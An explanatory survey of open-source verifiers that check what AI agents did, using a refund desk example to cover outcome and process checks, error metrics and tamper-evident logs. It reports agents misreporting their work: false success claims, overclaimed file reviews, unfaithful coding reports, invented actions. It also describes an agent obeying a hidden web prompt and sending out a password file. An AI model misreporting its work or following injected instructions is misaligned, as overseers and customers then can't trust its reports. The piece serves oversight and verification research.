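# Open-source verifiers of AI agent actions: how they work and how far they can be trusted

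## What does it mean to verify what an agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools (a database query, a payment request, a web browser), reads the results and chooses its next action, until it reaches a goal or stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings and write code. An agent usually ends with a short message about what it did, and that message can be wrong. A verifier is a program that takes the task and the evidence the agent left behind, and returns a verdict on what happened. Researchers and software companies have published many open-source verifiers. How far anyone can trust a verifier depends first on what it checks, and even for a single refund it could check many different things.

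### One refund, four runs

A customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund a $120 order. The shop keeps a 15% restocking fee ($18), so the customer is due $102. The shop's written procedure requires the agent to look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, pay the refund and then tell the customer. This example follows a simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test verifiers.

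A run is one attempt at the task, from the request to the final reply. The trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in a run. *E-valuator* (2025) writes it as (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where o₀ is the request and each action is followed by what the environment returned. A trace is the stored record of that sequence, and a transcript is a trace in readable text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, uses "trajectory", "trace" and "transcript" as synonyms, but it is better to distinguish them because a record of events can be incomplete or altered. The end state is what the files, databases and accounts contain after the run. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may write that a flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

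Now take four runs that all end with the same reply, "$102 has been refunded."

| Run | What the agent did | Outcome | Process | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | Confirmed eligibility, paid $102 | Right | Right | True |
| Missing refund | Confirmed eligibility, paid nothing | Wrong | Required step missing | False |
| Skipped check | Paid $102 without confirming eligibility | Right | Required step missing | True |
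| Overpayment | Confirmed eligibility, paid $120 | Wrong | Unauthorised amount | False |

An outcome check tests whether the run produced the requested result. In this case it would look in the payments database for a refund of $102 on this order, and it would catch the missing refund and the overpayment. It would pass the run that skipped the check, because that run ends in the same state as the correct refund. To tell those two runs apart, a verifier needs the trace and a process check, which tests whether the agent took the required steps in the right order and did nothing the rules forbid.

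Whether the agent's reply is true is another separate question. A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the end state shows otherwise, as with the missing refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) classified more than a third of the failures on one customer-service benchmark as false successes. The overpayment is also a false success, though the customer is unlikely to complain about it.

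A verifier that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the four apart, because its input is the same for all of them. Mohammadi confirmed this with a judge, a verifier that uses a language model to read the evidence and reach a verdict. The test used 151 pairs, each made of a sound run and a faulty copy deliberately given the same reply. When the judge was given only the request and reply, it gave both runs the same verdict in every pair. When Mohammadi let a model operate the desk for 60 runs, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 refund replies. But it never paid a wrong amount in those runs, so they don't show how it would have described one.

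### Why the steps matter when the result is right

The customer was eligible and got the right sum, but the agent didn't know this. If it skips the check again, the next customer may get a refund for an item that the shop does not take back. The payment system may not prevent this. The refund tool on Mohammadi's desk pays out whether or not anyone has confirmed eligibility, on the reasoning that a real payments interface would do the same.

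Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this kind of run a corrupt success because the agent reaches the right end state by breaking the procedure. They re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the model and the domain. They used GPT-5 as a judge for most of the flagging and also analysed 131 cases by hand. Their definition of procedure covers much more than the order of tool calls. An agent can violate it by disobeying the policy, describing the policy incorrectly, misreporting data from the tools, telling the customer it did something it hadn't done, or ignoring a customer's stated preference. The 27–78% range therefore includes many kinds of violation besides skipped eligibility checks.

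Process violations also differ greatly in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, an open-source tool that derives rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. In its worked example, a customer asks an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the correct two, and the benchmark gives the run full marks, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent had put text for the customer and a tool call in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It had also remarked that the new itinerary made more sense, and it never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. Skipping that lookup could matter, since tools sometimes fail silently, while the remark did no harm. However, the lookup requirement came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, not from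 an explicit airline rule. The value of a process check therefore depends on how well a person or a model has chosen the required steps.

An agent can also pass the process check and fail the outcome check. Suppose the payment service is down, and the agent does everything properly and tells the customer that the refund has not gone through. The outcome is a failure, but the agent is not to blame. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give full process credit to a shopping agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login wall. By "process" they mean how well the agent carried out each part of the task, whereas Cao and colleagues and the AgentPex paper are mostly concerned with whether it kept to the rules. From here on, "process check" means a check against rules.

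Sometimes only the agent's process can be checked. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes test environments for AI systems that do research, notes that an outcome check may have to wait for laboratory work or depend on proprietary data. Its design also hides the outcome from the process verifier, so a lucky result cannot make the steps look better than they were.

### What nobody asked for, and what nobody allowed

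Suppose the agent pays the $102 refund but also cancels the customer's subscription. A check for the refund would pass, and so might a process check if the procedure never mentions subscriptions. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, therefore had experts answer separate questions about each of 1,302 web-browsing runs, including whether the agent had succeeded and whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. An agent that buys several irrelevant products on the way to the requested one is marked down for side effects whether or not it succeeded. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone, so Rosset and colleagues have their verifier make a separate pass over the trajectory to look for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as adding a warranty to a purchase.

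A separate question is whether the agent was authorised to take the action for this person. An agent can follow every step of the refund process and still refund someone who does not own the order. Authorisation also covers limits on amounts. In Anthropic's illustrative refund task, one check requires the refund to be $100 or less. The correct refund of $102 would fail that check unless someone with the authority to approve it had done so. The agent's trajectory could be identical with or without that approval, so a verifier can only tell whether the refund was authorised if its evidence includes the limit and the approval.

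### What goes in and what comes out

In its simplest form, then, a verifier is a function:

V(task, evidence) → verdict

The task has to include the rules that apply, or there is nothing to check the process against. The evidence may be the reply, the trace, the end state or a combination. Many verifiers return only "success" or "failure", which is too coarse for most uses. A strict verifier should fail the missing refund, the skipped check and the overpayment alike, but the shop owes a customer $102 in the first case, should find out why its agent skips a control in the second, and has lost $18 in the third. Rosset and colleagues make the same complaint about binary verdicts, and their own verifier returns a process score, an outcome verdict and a diagnosis of what went wrong. A verifier should also be able to abstain when the evidence does not settle the question. For example, if the payments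 database is unreachable, it cannot justify answering either "refunded" or "not refunded".

Verification in this sense happens after the run. A control that acts during the run, such as one that refuses to release money until the agent has confirmed eligibility, can prevent harm that a verifier could only report. But the verifier can examine the whole run, including the end state. *E-valuator* takes an intermediate approach, in which a verifier scores the trajectory after every step. These scores can only estimate how the run is going, because the final result does not exist yet.

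Checking one run is also different from scoring a model on a benchmark, which measures how the agent performs in general. Anthropic's guide, for example, uses pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of doing so three times in a row. A benchmark score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because the errors can cancel. If a verifier wrongly passes 10 runs in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10, the success rate it reports is correct even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong. That may be tolerable for ranking models, but not when the wrongly passed runs leave 10 customers without their money. Benchmark designers have also usually written down the correct end state beforehand, which nobody has done for requests to a live support desk.

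### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a failed or faulty run, and a false alarm when it rejects or flags a sound one. Passing the run with the missing refund is a false acceptance. Anthropic's guide describes a case that looks like a false alarm. The model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the benchmark marked the run as failed. People could disagree about whether the benchmark was wrong, since the airline might also have considered the run a failure.

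Papers often report a "false positive rate" instead, which can mean either error. Mohammadi treats a fault as the positive result, so a false positive there is a false alarm. Rosset and colleagues treat success as the positive result, so theirs is a false acceptance. In a single paper, Lù and colleagues use "positive" to mean success when they score judges on task completion, but the presence of a side effect when they score them on side effects. All the figures below are given as false acceptances or false alarms, whatever the original label.

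The same ambiguity affects precision and recall. Precision is the share of a verifier's positive verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. Take 100 runs, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound runs (80) | 70 | 10 false alarms |
| Faulty runs (20) | 5 false acceptances | 15 |

The verifier flagged 25 runs as faulty and was right about 15, so if "positive" means a fault, its precision is 60%. It found 15 of the 20 faults, so its recall is 75%. If "positive" means a success, its precision is 70 out of 75, or 93%, and its recall is 70 out of 80, or 88%. Both sets of figures describe the same verdicts on the same runs, but a hurried reader could think they came from two different verifiers.

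Precision also depends on the share of runs that are faulty. If this verifier checked 1,600 runs, of which 5% were faulty, and made errors at the same rates, it would catch 60 of the 80 faulty runs and raise 190 false alarms. Its precision on faults would fall from 60% to 24%.

Many papers summarise agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

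κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the verifier agrees with the labels on 85 of 100 runs. The labels mark 80% of the runs as sound and the verifier accepts 75%, so two raters judging independently at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65 of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A verifier that accepted everything would agree with the labels 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero, which is the main reason to prefer kappa to plain agreement. Kappa doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false alarms, though one may do far more harm than the other. It also treats the human labels as correct, even though people disagree about runs too. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label part of their data, the two experts agreed on success in 89.3% of cases.

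### What "open source" covers

An open-source verifier can publish its code, the prompts it sends to a language model, the rules it applies, and the test data behind its accuracy claims. Few projects publish all four. Mohammadi comes close, releasing the code, the prompts, 400 labelled runs and all 2,000 raw verdicts, and using judges built on models whose weights anyone can download. Rosset and colleagues release their verifier and a set of human-labelled runs, but the verdicts come from GPT-5.2, a closed model. AgentPex's source code is public, but a language model derives the rules separately for each trace, so the repository shows how the tool makes its rules but not which rules it applied to a given run.

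The part of an open-source verifier that is most often closed is the model. Anyone can read the verifier's prompts and the code that combines the model's answers, but a company controls the model that produces the judgement. If the company changes or withdraws that model, the same code and prompts may return different verdicts.

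## How often do agents report work they did not do?

If an agent admits that it failed, the customer can try something else. Advani measured how often agents fail but claim success, using two benchmarks in which a program checks the end state.

The first, τ²-bench, is the successor to τ-bench and adds a telecoms company to the airline and the shop. Advani took 9,876 published runs by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent had failed in 1,730 of them, and Advani searched its last message in each of these for set phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. The search found 616 false successes, where the message contained a claim and no admission, and 753 honest failures, where it contained an admission and no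 claim. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels agreed with the phrase search for 91.5% of 200 sorted runs.

The phrase search does not test whether the claimed action took place. If an agent moves a booking to the wrong flight and writes that the booking "has been updated", the run counts as a false success. The 616 therefore include work that agents did wrongly as well as work they never did.

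False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since there is just one such domain and it produced 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it replies, but it tended to reason that an action should have worked without looking up whether it had.

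The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so labeling the runs doesn't require a phrase search. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which never wrote "fail", and all runs that stopped without writing a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success".

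### A percentage of what?

These percentages are shares of failures, and they say little about how often a user will meet a false claim. The same counts give very different figures with other denominators:

| False successes as a share of | τ²-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 616 of 1,730 (36%) | 1,425 of 1,879 (76%) |
| Runs that claim success | 616 of about 8,762 (7%) | 1,425 of 2,014 (71%) |
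| All runs | 616 of 9,876 (6%) | 1,425 of 3,510 (41%) |

The 7% is based on the assumption that every successful τ²-bench run ended with a claim of completion. If some didn't, the true share is higher. The AppWorld column covers only the two designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and its first row leaves out runs with no status.

The middle row is the relevant one for a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed", while the company running the support desk needs the last row to estimate how many customers will be misled. The last row is an average, and the rate differs between domains. Without telecoms, about 10% of all τ²-bench runs were false successes.

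The share of failures that an agent reports as successes can also rise while the agent is getting better. Suppose an agent fails 40 times in 100 and falsely claims success in 10 of those failures. Its successor fails 10 times in 100 and falsely claims success in 5. False successes have risen from 25% to 50% of failures, but half as many customers have been misled.

AppWorld's figures are high in every row, mainly because its agents were bad at the tasks. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old models now. Only 589 of the agents' 2,014 reports of success were true.

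### Judges against word counts

Advani then tested whether a judge could identify the false successes without seeing the benchmark's answer. Advani measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

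Five models served as judges, each under five conditions. In one, the judge had to work through a checklist, and in another it saw only the customer's requests and the tool results. Three of the models also got the official task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. The best score overall, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Advani argues that judges mistake confident closing language for evidence of completion. But removing the message only raised Sonnet's score from 0.58 to 0.64, so the wording can't be the only cause of the judges' errors.

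Much simpler programs did better. They counted the words and word pairs in a run, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and learned from labelled examples which ones were associated with false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data.

The study's most striking comparison is less reliable, because the two methods' test sets must have contained very different shares of false successes. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Of the runs the judge flagged, 58% were false successes, which is 5.8 for every 100 runs tested. If those 5.8 were 13% of the false successes, the judge's test set must have contained about 45 per 100 runs, and no judge could have caught more than 22% of them with 10 flags. The same arithmetic gives only about 7 per 100 for the classifier's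 test set. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

The judges' poor result on AppWorld, an AUROC of 0.54 at best, is even less informative. The test set consisted of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" for all 200 runs. A perfect judge would have given every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

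The classifiers' scores also call for caution, because the τ²-bench classifier may be recognising how the false successes were selected. Advani found them by looking for phrases such as "successfully", but the successful runs did not have to contain such a phrase. Removing the classifier's 30 strongest clues and retraining it barely changed its score, which is reassuring, but it still relied on patterns specific to particular agents and domains. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.67 to 0.70. One trained on agents from 2024 scored 0.73 on the newer ones. A business using this method would have to label some of its own runs first, and would probably have to do so again after changing its agent. Even when the agents and domains matched the training data, half of the runs flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

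This is a workshop paper by a single author, and its judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old models. A separate experiment also gives reason to doubt judges, at least on this benchmark. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 new τ²-bench runs, in which a judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

### Newer agents, and what they leave out

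The problem persists in better models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a tedious job well within their abilities. Each agent had to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and report the scope of its review. The files all fitted into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The test was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen one line that appeared nowhere else.

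In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file out. It claimed a complete review anyway in 35.9% of all runs, did not mention the gap in 18.7%, and admitted that the review was incomplete in only 13.3%.

Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of 100 runs, but it never left a gap in its review unmentioned without also making that claim. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 8 runs, but in 54 others it simply didn't mention the gap. A verifier that checked only for false statements would rate Grok as more honest, although Grok misled its user more often.

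These false claims conceal missed problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to hand parts of the review to subagents improved coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

The study does not give a general rate of false reporting. It has only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding after simpler collections failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They measured coverage with a program but used a language model to determine what the final reply claimed.

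The closest figure for ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared a sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with the session records. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. This test is broader than false success, since one unsupported sentence in an otherwise accurate report is enough. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to log their work in public repositories, so the figure may not hold for company codebases.

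Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected. Very few were pure inventions, since only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In 235, the agent exaggerated what real work had achieved. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request the developer cared about had not changed. A verifier that looked only for evidence of activity would have accepted this report. A detector the same researchers built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, so the weak judges in Advani's study are not a good guide to what current models can do.

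Agents do sometimes invent actions outright, though. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes an OpenAI model that reported actions it had not taken. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the model's training, in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not run o3 on the same files, so the new training may have helped without solving the problem.

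### Successes that hide violations

Advani looked for false claims only in runs that had failed. Cao and colleagues examined the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes and found violations in 27–78% of them. This is the opposite error, where the benchmark passes a run that it arguably should not.

The study tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four attempts at each task. A GPT-5 judge then read the shop's or airline's policy, the correct answer and the full transcript. It checked for policy breaches, false statements, ignored preferences and questions the agent had left unanswered. Any violation disqualified the run. GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi, although it had scored higher than Kimi when only outcomes counted.

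Many of these violations are also false reports. In the airline cases that Cao and colleagues analysed by hand, incorrect statements about policy, data or the agent's own actions made up 54% of GPT-5's violations, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. Claims that did not match the agent's actions accounted for 19%, 2% and 15% respectively. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their confirmation and then never made the tool call. The 6% from τ²-bench excludes all of these cases, because a run with the correct end state cannot count as a false success, whatever the agent told the customer.

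The manual analysis confirmed 94–95% of the flagged cases as real violations, but it covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as other models' runs.

The size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Sharma and colleagues, whose AgentPex tool checks many small instructions, found at least one breach in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs with perfect scores, all by the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Im cites a lower figure from Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that 8–17% of the calls that changed the database in the benchmark's airline tasks broke policy even though the final state was correct. That figure is a share of individual calls rather than runs, and one run can contain several such calls.

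*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests current models as agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, and it broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs. Across all runs, most permission breaches concerned the patient's consent. Agents broke a rule in 11% of completed runs at the easiest difficulty level and 45% at the hardest.

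## Which records can a verifier trust, and for what?

Advani could count false successes because the two benchmarks had their own records of the end state. On a live support desk, a verifier has only the records that somebody chose to keep, usually written by the company that runs the agent (the operator). The agent's closing message is asserted evidence, because it is only the agent's account of what it did. A lookup in the payments database after the run is attested evidence, because it shows the resulting state. The verifier VeriCUA builds this distinction into its rules. A trace usually mixes the two, since it contains both the agent's words and tool results recorded by the agent's own software.

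### Five places to record a refund

The table lists five places where a company can capture evidence of the refund. The last column assumes that the record covers the whole run and includes the details of every call.

| Where | Who could falsify it | What it misses | Faulty runs it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply | The agent | Whatever the agent leaves out | None |
| Hooks inside the agent program | The operator, or any code in the same program | Events before the hook starts, child processes | Missing refund, skipped check, overpayment |
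| A proxy between agent and tools | Whoever runs the proxy | Traffic that goes around it, work inside the agent program | Missing refund, skipped check, overpayment |
| The operating system | Whoever administers the machine | Events on other machines | All three, but only if it also captures the content of the agent's traffic |
| The payment system's own records | The owner of the payment system | Steps that change nothing there | Missing refund, overpayment |

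A hook is code that runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as a tool call. Many agent programs use hooks to produce spans, which are timed records of single operations in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. A hook can only record the events that the program passes to it. Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* describes the gaps in AgentTrace, Khare's own open-source recorder. A hook may start after the session has begun, and a command may launch a child process that the hook doesn't follow. These gaps can cause false alarms as well as false acceptances. If the agent confirmed the customer's eligibility before the hook started, the correct refund leaves the same trace as the refund where the agent skipped the check.

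Khare proposes labeling each fact in a trace as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. For example, "test suite passed" might come from the test program's exit code or from the agent's summary, and a verifier should treat the two differently. AgentTrace has no overall measure of this kind yet.

A hook can also record an event without the details a verifier needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) scores logs separately on coverage (whether an action appears) and fidelity (whether the log has enough fields to reconstruct it). If a span shows a call to the refund tool but leaves out the amount, the action is covered, but a verifier cannot tell whether the refund was $102 or $120. A judge that receives a shortened record has the same problem.

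Gaps also occur in widely used software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records written by harnesses, the programs that call the model, run its tools and keep the log. The study ran SWE-agent, a well-known harness for coding agents, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for another, but it logged neither the refused reply nor its own refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 looked complete and orderly but had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

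A proxy receives each call from the agent and forwards it to the tool. Because the proxy runs outside the agent program, a malfunctioning agent cannot rewrite the proxy's log. But the proxy records only what passes through it. A proxy between the agent and its model also misses any database read or file write that the agent's own code makes directly. Kuan, in *Show HN*, gives this as the reason for building a recorder into the agent program instead. An operator can reduce what a proxy misses by blocking every other route. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of them.

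Recording in the operating system catches child processes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source recorder built on eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The recorder logs which processes start, which files they open and which network connections they make. It follows every descendant of the agent's process, so if a script appears in the agent's trace as one "execute" call, the recorder captures everything the script launched. It also reads the agent's messages to and from the model by attaching to the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It then uses timing, parent processes and any matching file names or commands to link a model's reply to the system events that came after it.

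In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's password file to an outside server. The recorder, AgentSight, captured the whole sequence as 521 events, which it merged into 37. Recording slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% over three coding tasks, each run only three times. Zheng and colleagues call the kernel and the network tamper-proof places to observe an agent. An agent without administrator rights can't tamper with the recording there, but the operator can switch the recorder off. AgentSight would also be unable to read messages from a program that brings its own encryption code.

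On the refund desk, AgentSight could capture the model's request to pay $120, but not whether the payment went through, because the payment service runs on another machine. To confirm the payment, a verifier needs the payment system's own records, which the agent can change only by making or reversing a payment. Those records establish the amount paid, but they may not show whether the agent checked eligibility, since a lookup usually doesn't change any data.

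### What a hash chain proves

A record that is complete on the day of the run can still change afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable, and most such logs use a hash chain. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Each log entry rᵢ gets the hash

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. Suppose the overpayment left three entries:

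- r₁: eligibility confirmed
- r₂: $120 refunded
- r₃: customer told that "$102 has been refunded"

The log stores records r₁, r₂ and r₃ with the hashes h₁, h₂ and h₃. If someone changes r₂ to "$102 refunded", anyone who recomputes H(h₁ ‖ r₂) will get a different value from the stored h₂. Replacing h₂ as well only moves the mismatch to the third entry, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂.

The operator can avoid the mismatch by recomputing every hash after the change. It deletes r₂ and stores r₃ with a new hash, H(h₁ ‖ r₃). The log now has two entries and every hash in it is correct. The calculation requires no secret, so the operator can do it as easily as the person checking the log.

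A witness outside the operator's control can expose this deletion by storing checkpoints, each of which records the number of entries and the latest hash. The checkpoint after the original run records 3 and h₃, so a log with two entries does not match. The operator could add a harmless third entry to restore the count, but the latest hash would still differ from h₃. If the log has grown to 50 entries by the next check, the witness can check that the hash at the third entry is still h₃. This protects only entries made before the latest checkpoint. With daily checkpoints, the operator has up to a day to rewrite new entries.

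But if the software had never written r₂, the witness would have received the number 2 and the hash H(h₁ ‖ r₃) from the start, and the log would always match them.

### Halo-record

Kuan's open-source Python package *halo-record* puts these ideas into practice. A developer wraps the agent's main function with one line of code, and the package writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line of a log. To compute a record's hash, it inserts the previous record's hash into the record, puts the fields into a standard form and applies SHA-256. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Halo-record can also import OpenTelemetry spans and proxy logs into the same chain, and tags each record with its source.

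The command `halo verify` recomputes the chain, `halo anchor` sends the count and latest hash to a witness, and `halo anchor --check` compares the log with what the witness holds. On the refund desk, this comparison would reveal that the shop had deleted the record of the overpayment after a checkpoint. The log may not show the overpayment, though, because halo-record protects private data by storing a hash and a redacted summary of each call's arguments. If the summary omits the amount, an outsider has to ask the shop for the original request and can then check it against the hash.

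Halo-record's documentation overstates what the chain can prove. It describes the log as an "audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". It says the vendor could delete records and recompute the chain, or never write them at all, but that the chain rules out editing and reordering. Readers of Kuan's launch post correctly objected that a vendor could just as easily edit or reorder records and then recompute the chain. Until someone outside the vendor holds a hash, the chain reveals changes only if whoever made them didn't recompute it. Kuan replied that customers would have to demand regular checkpoints, and that a missed checkpoint would be visible. The documentation also says the witness check gives a "completeness verdict", but the check covers only records that the package wrote. Since halo-record runs inside the agent program, other code in that program could bypass it.

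Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness gives the customer no assurance if the vendor runs it. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness. When the article appeared in August 2026, Kuan said most users were engineers and security researchers trying out the package. Kuan also pointed to the July intrusion at Hugging Face, where investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. A hash chain would not have recovered the missing logs.

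*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) secures the chain differently, with a keyed hash that nobody can compute without a secret key. This method detected all 500 tampering attempts, in which an attacker without the key changed, deleted or reordered entries or forged their hashes. But an operator who has the key can still recompute the chain.

Tsvetkov's *How to prove what your AI agent actually did* describes soma, an open-source tool that sends the latest hash in its chain of entries to a public timestamp authority. The authority signs the hash with the time, so any later change to the entries before that point would contradict the timestamp. Tsvetkov says an operator can still write false entries as events happen. An operator could also have two versions of the chain timestamped and later produce whichever one suits it, unless someone keeps a list of everything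 submitted.

A chain can break without anyone tampering with it. The documentation of *waxseal*, another open-source logger, describes a company that added fields to its hash calculation without marking which version each row had used. Every old row then failed the check. Waxseal avoids this by checking each row under the rules that applied when it wrote the row.

### When the log leaves something out

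Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that sealing a log cannot make up for a missing entry. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund in March. In one possible history, the agent paid two refunds and a manager had approved both. In another, it also paid a third without approval, and the agent's software left that refund out of the log. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and the witness's checkpoints are identical in both histories, so a verifier that answers either "all approved" or "not all approved" would be wrong in one of them. To never be wrong, it must abstain. The same holds whenever an unapproved refund could occur without changing any record outside the control of the agent and its operator.

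Disproving the claim is easier, since a single refund without an approval is enough. But the verifier still needs to know that the list of approvals is complete. If a storage failure has destroyed part of the list, an approval that the manager gave may be missing.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented law firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, lists four. Comparing the two records reveals a discrepancy that no check of the agent's log alone could find. It doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because the gateway records only the account, which a person may also have used. Zhao calls that email "undecidable" until the gateway can identify the program that sent it.

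In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before the agent sent an email, but the authorisation server's complete records contain no approval for it. The email broke the firm's policy, which requires an approval on that server naming the recipient and the attachment. An agent that records its own approvals could record one that nobody gave. Approval for a refund should likewise come from a system the agent doesn't write to, and should name the order and the amount.

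### A second account of the run

Dai and colleagues compared sealing a log with checking it against another log. They gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify the log during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check, but comparing them with a second log, which a separate process kept outside the harness, exposed the falsification in every run.

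This second log, called a ledger, records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares it with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the harness's log is an invention or an alteration. In the most careful test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before producing any logs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no invented entries in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and these were real events that SWE-agent itself had left out.

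In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used the exceptions that the researchers had written beforehand. It flagged only 1 unaltered log after they extended the exceptions, mostly to cover a run's final tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. A company that adopts this method will probably need to adjust the exceptions in a similar way for each log format.

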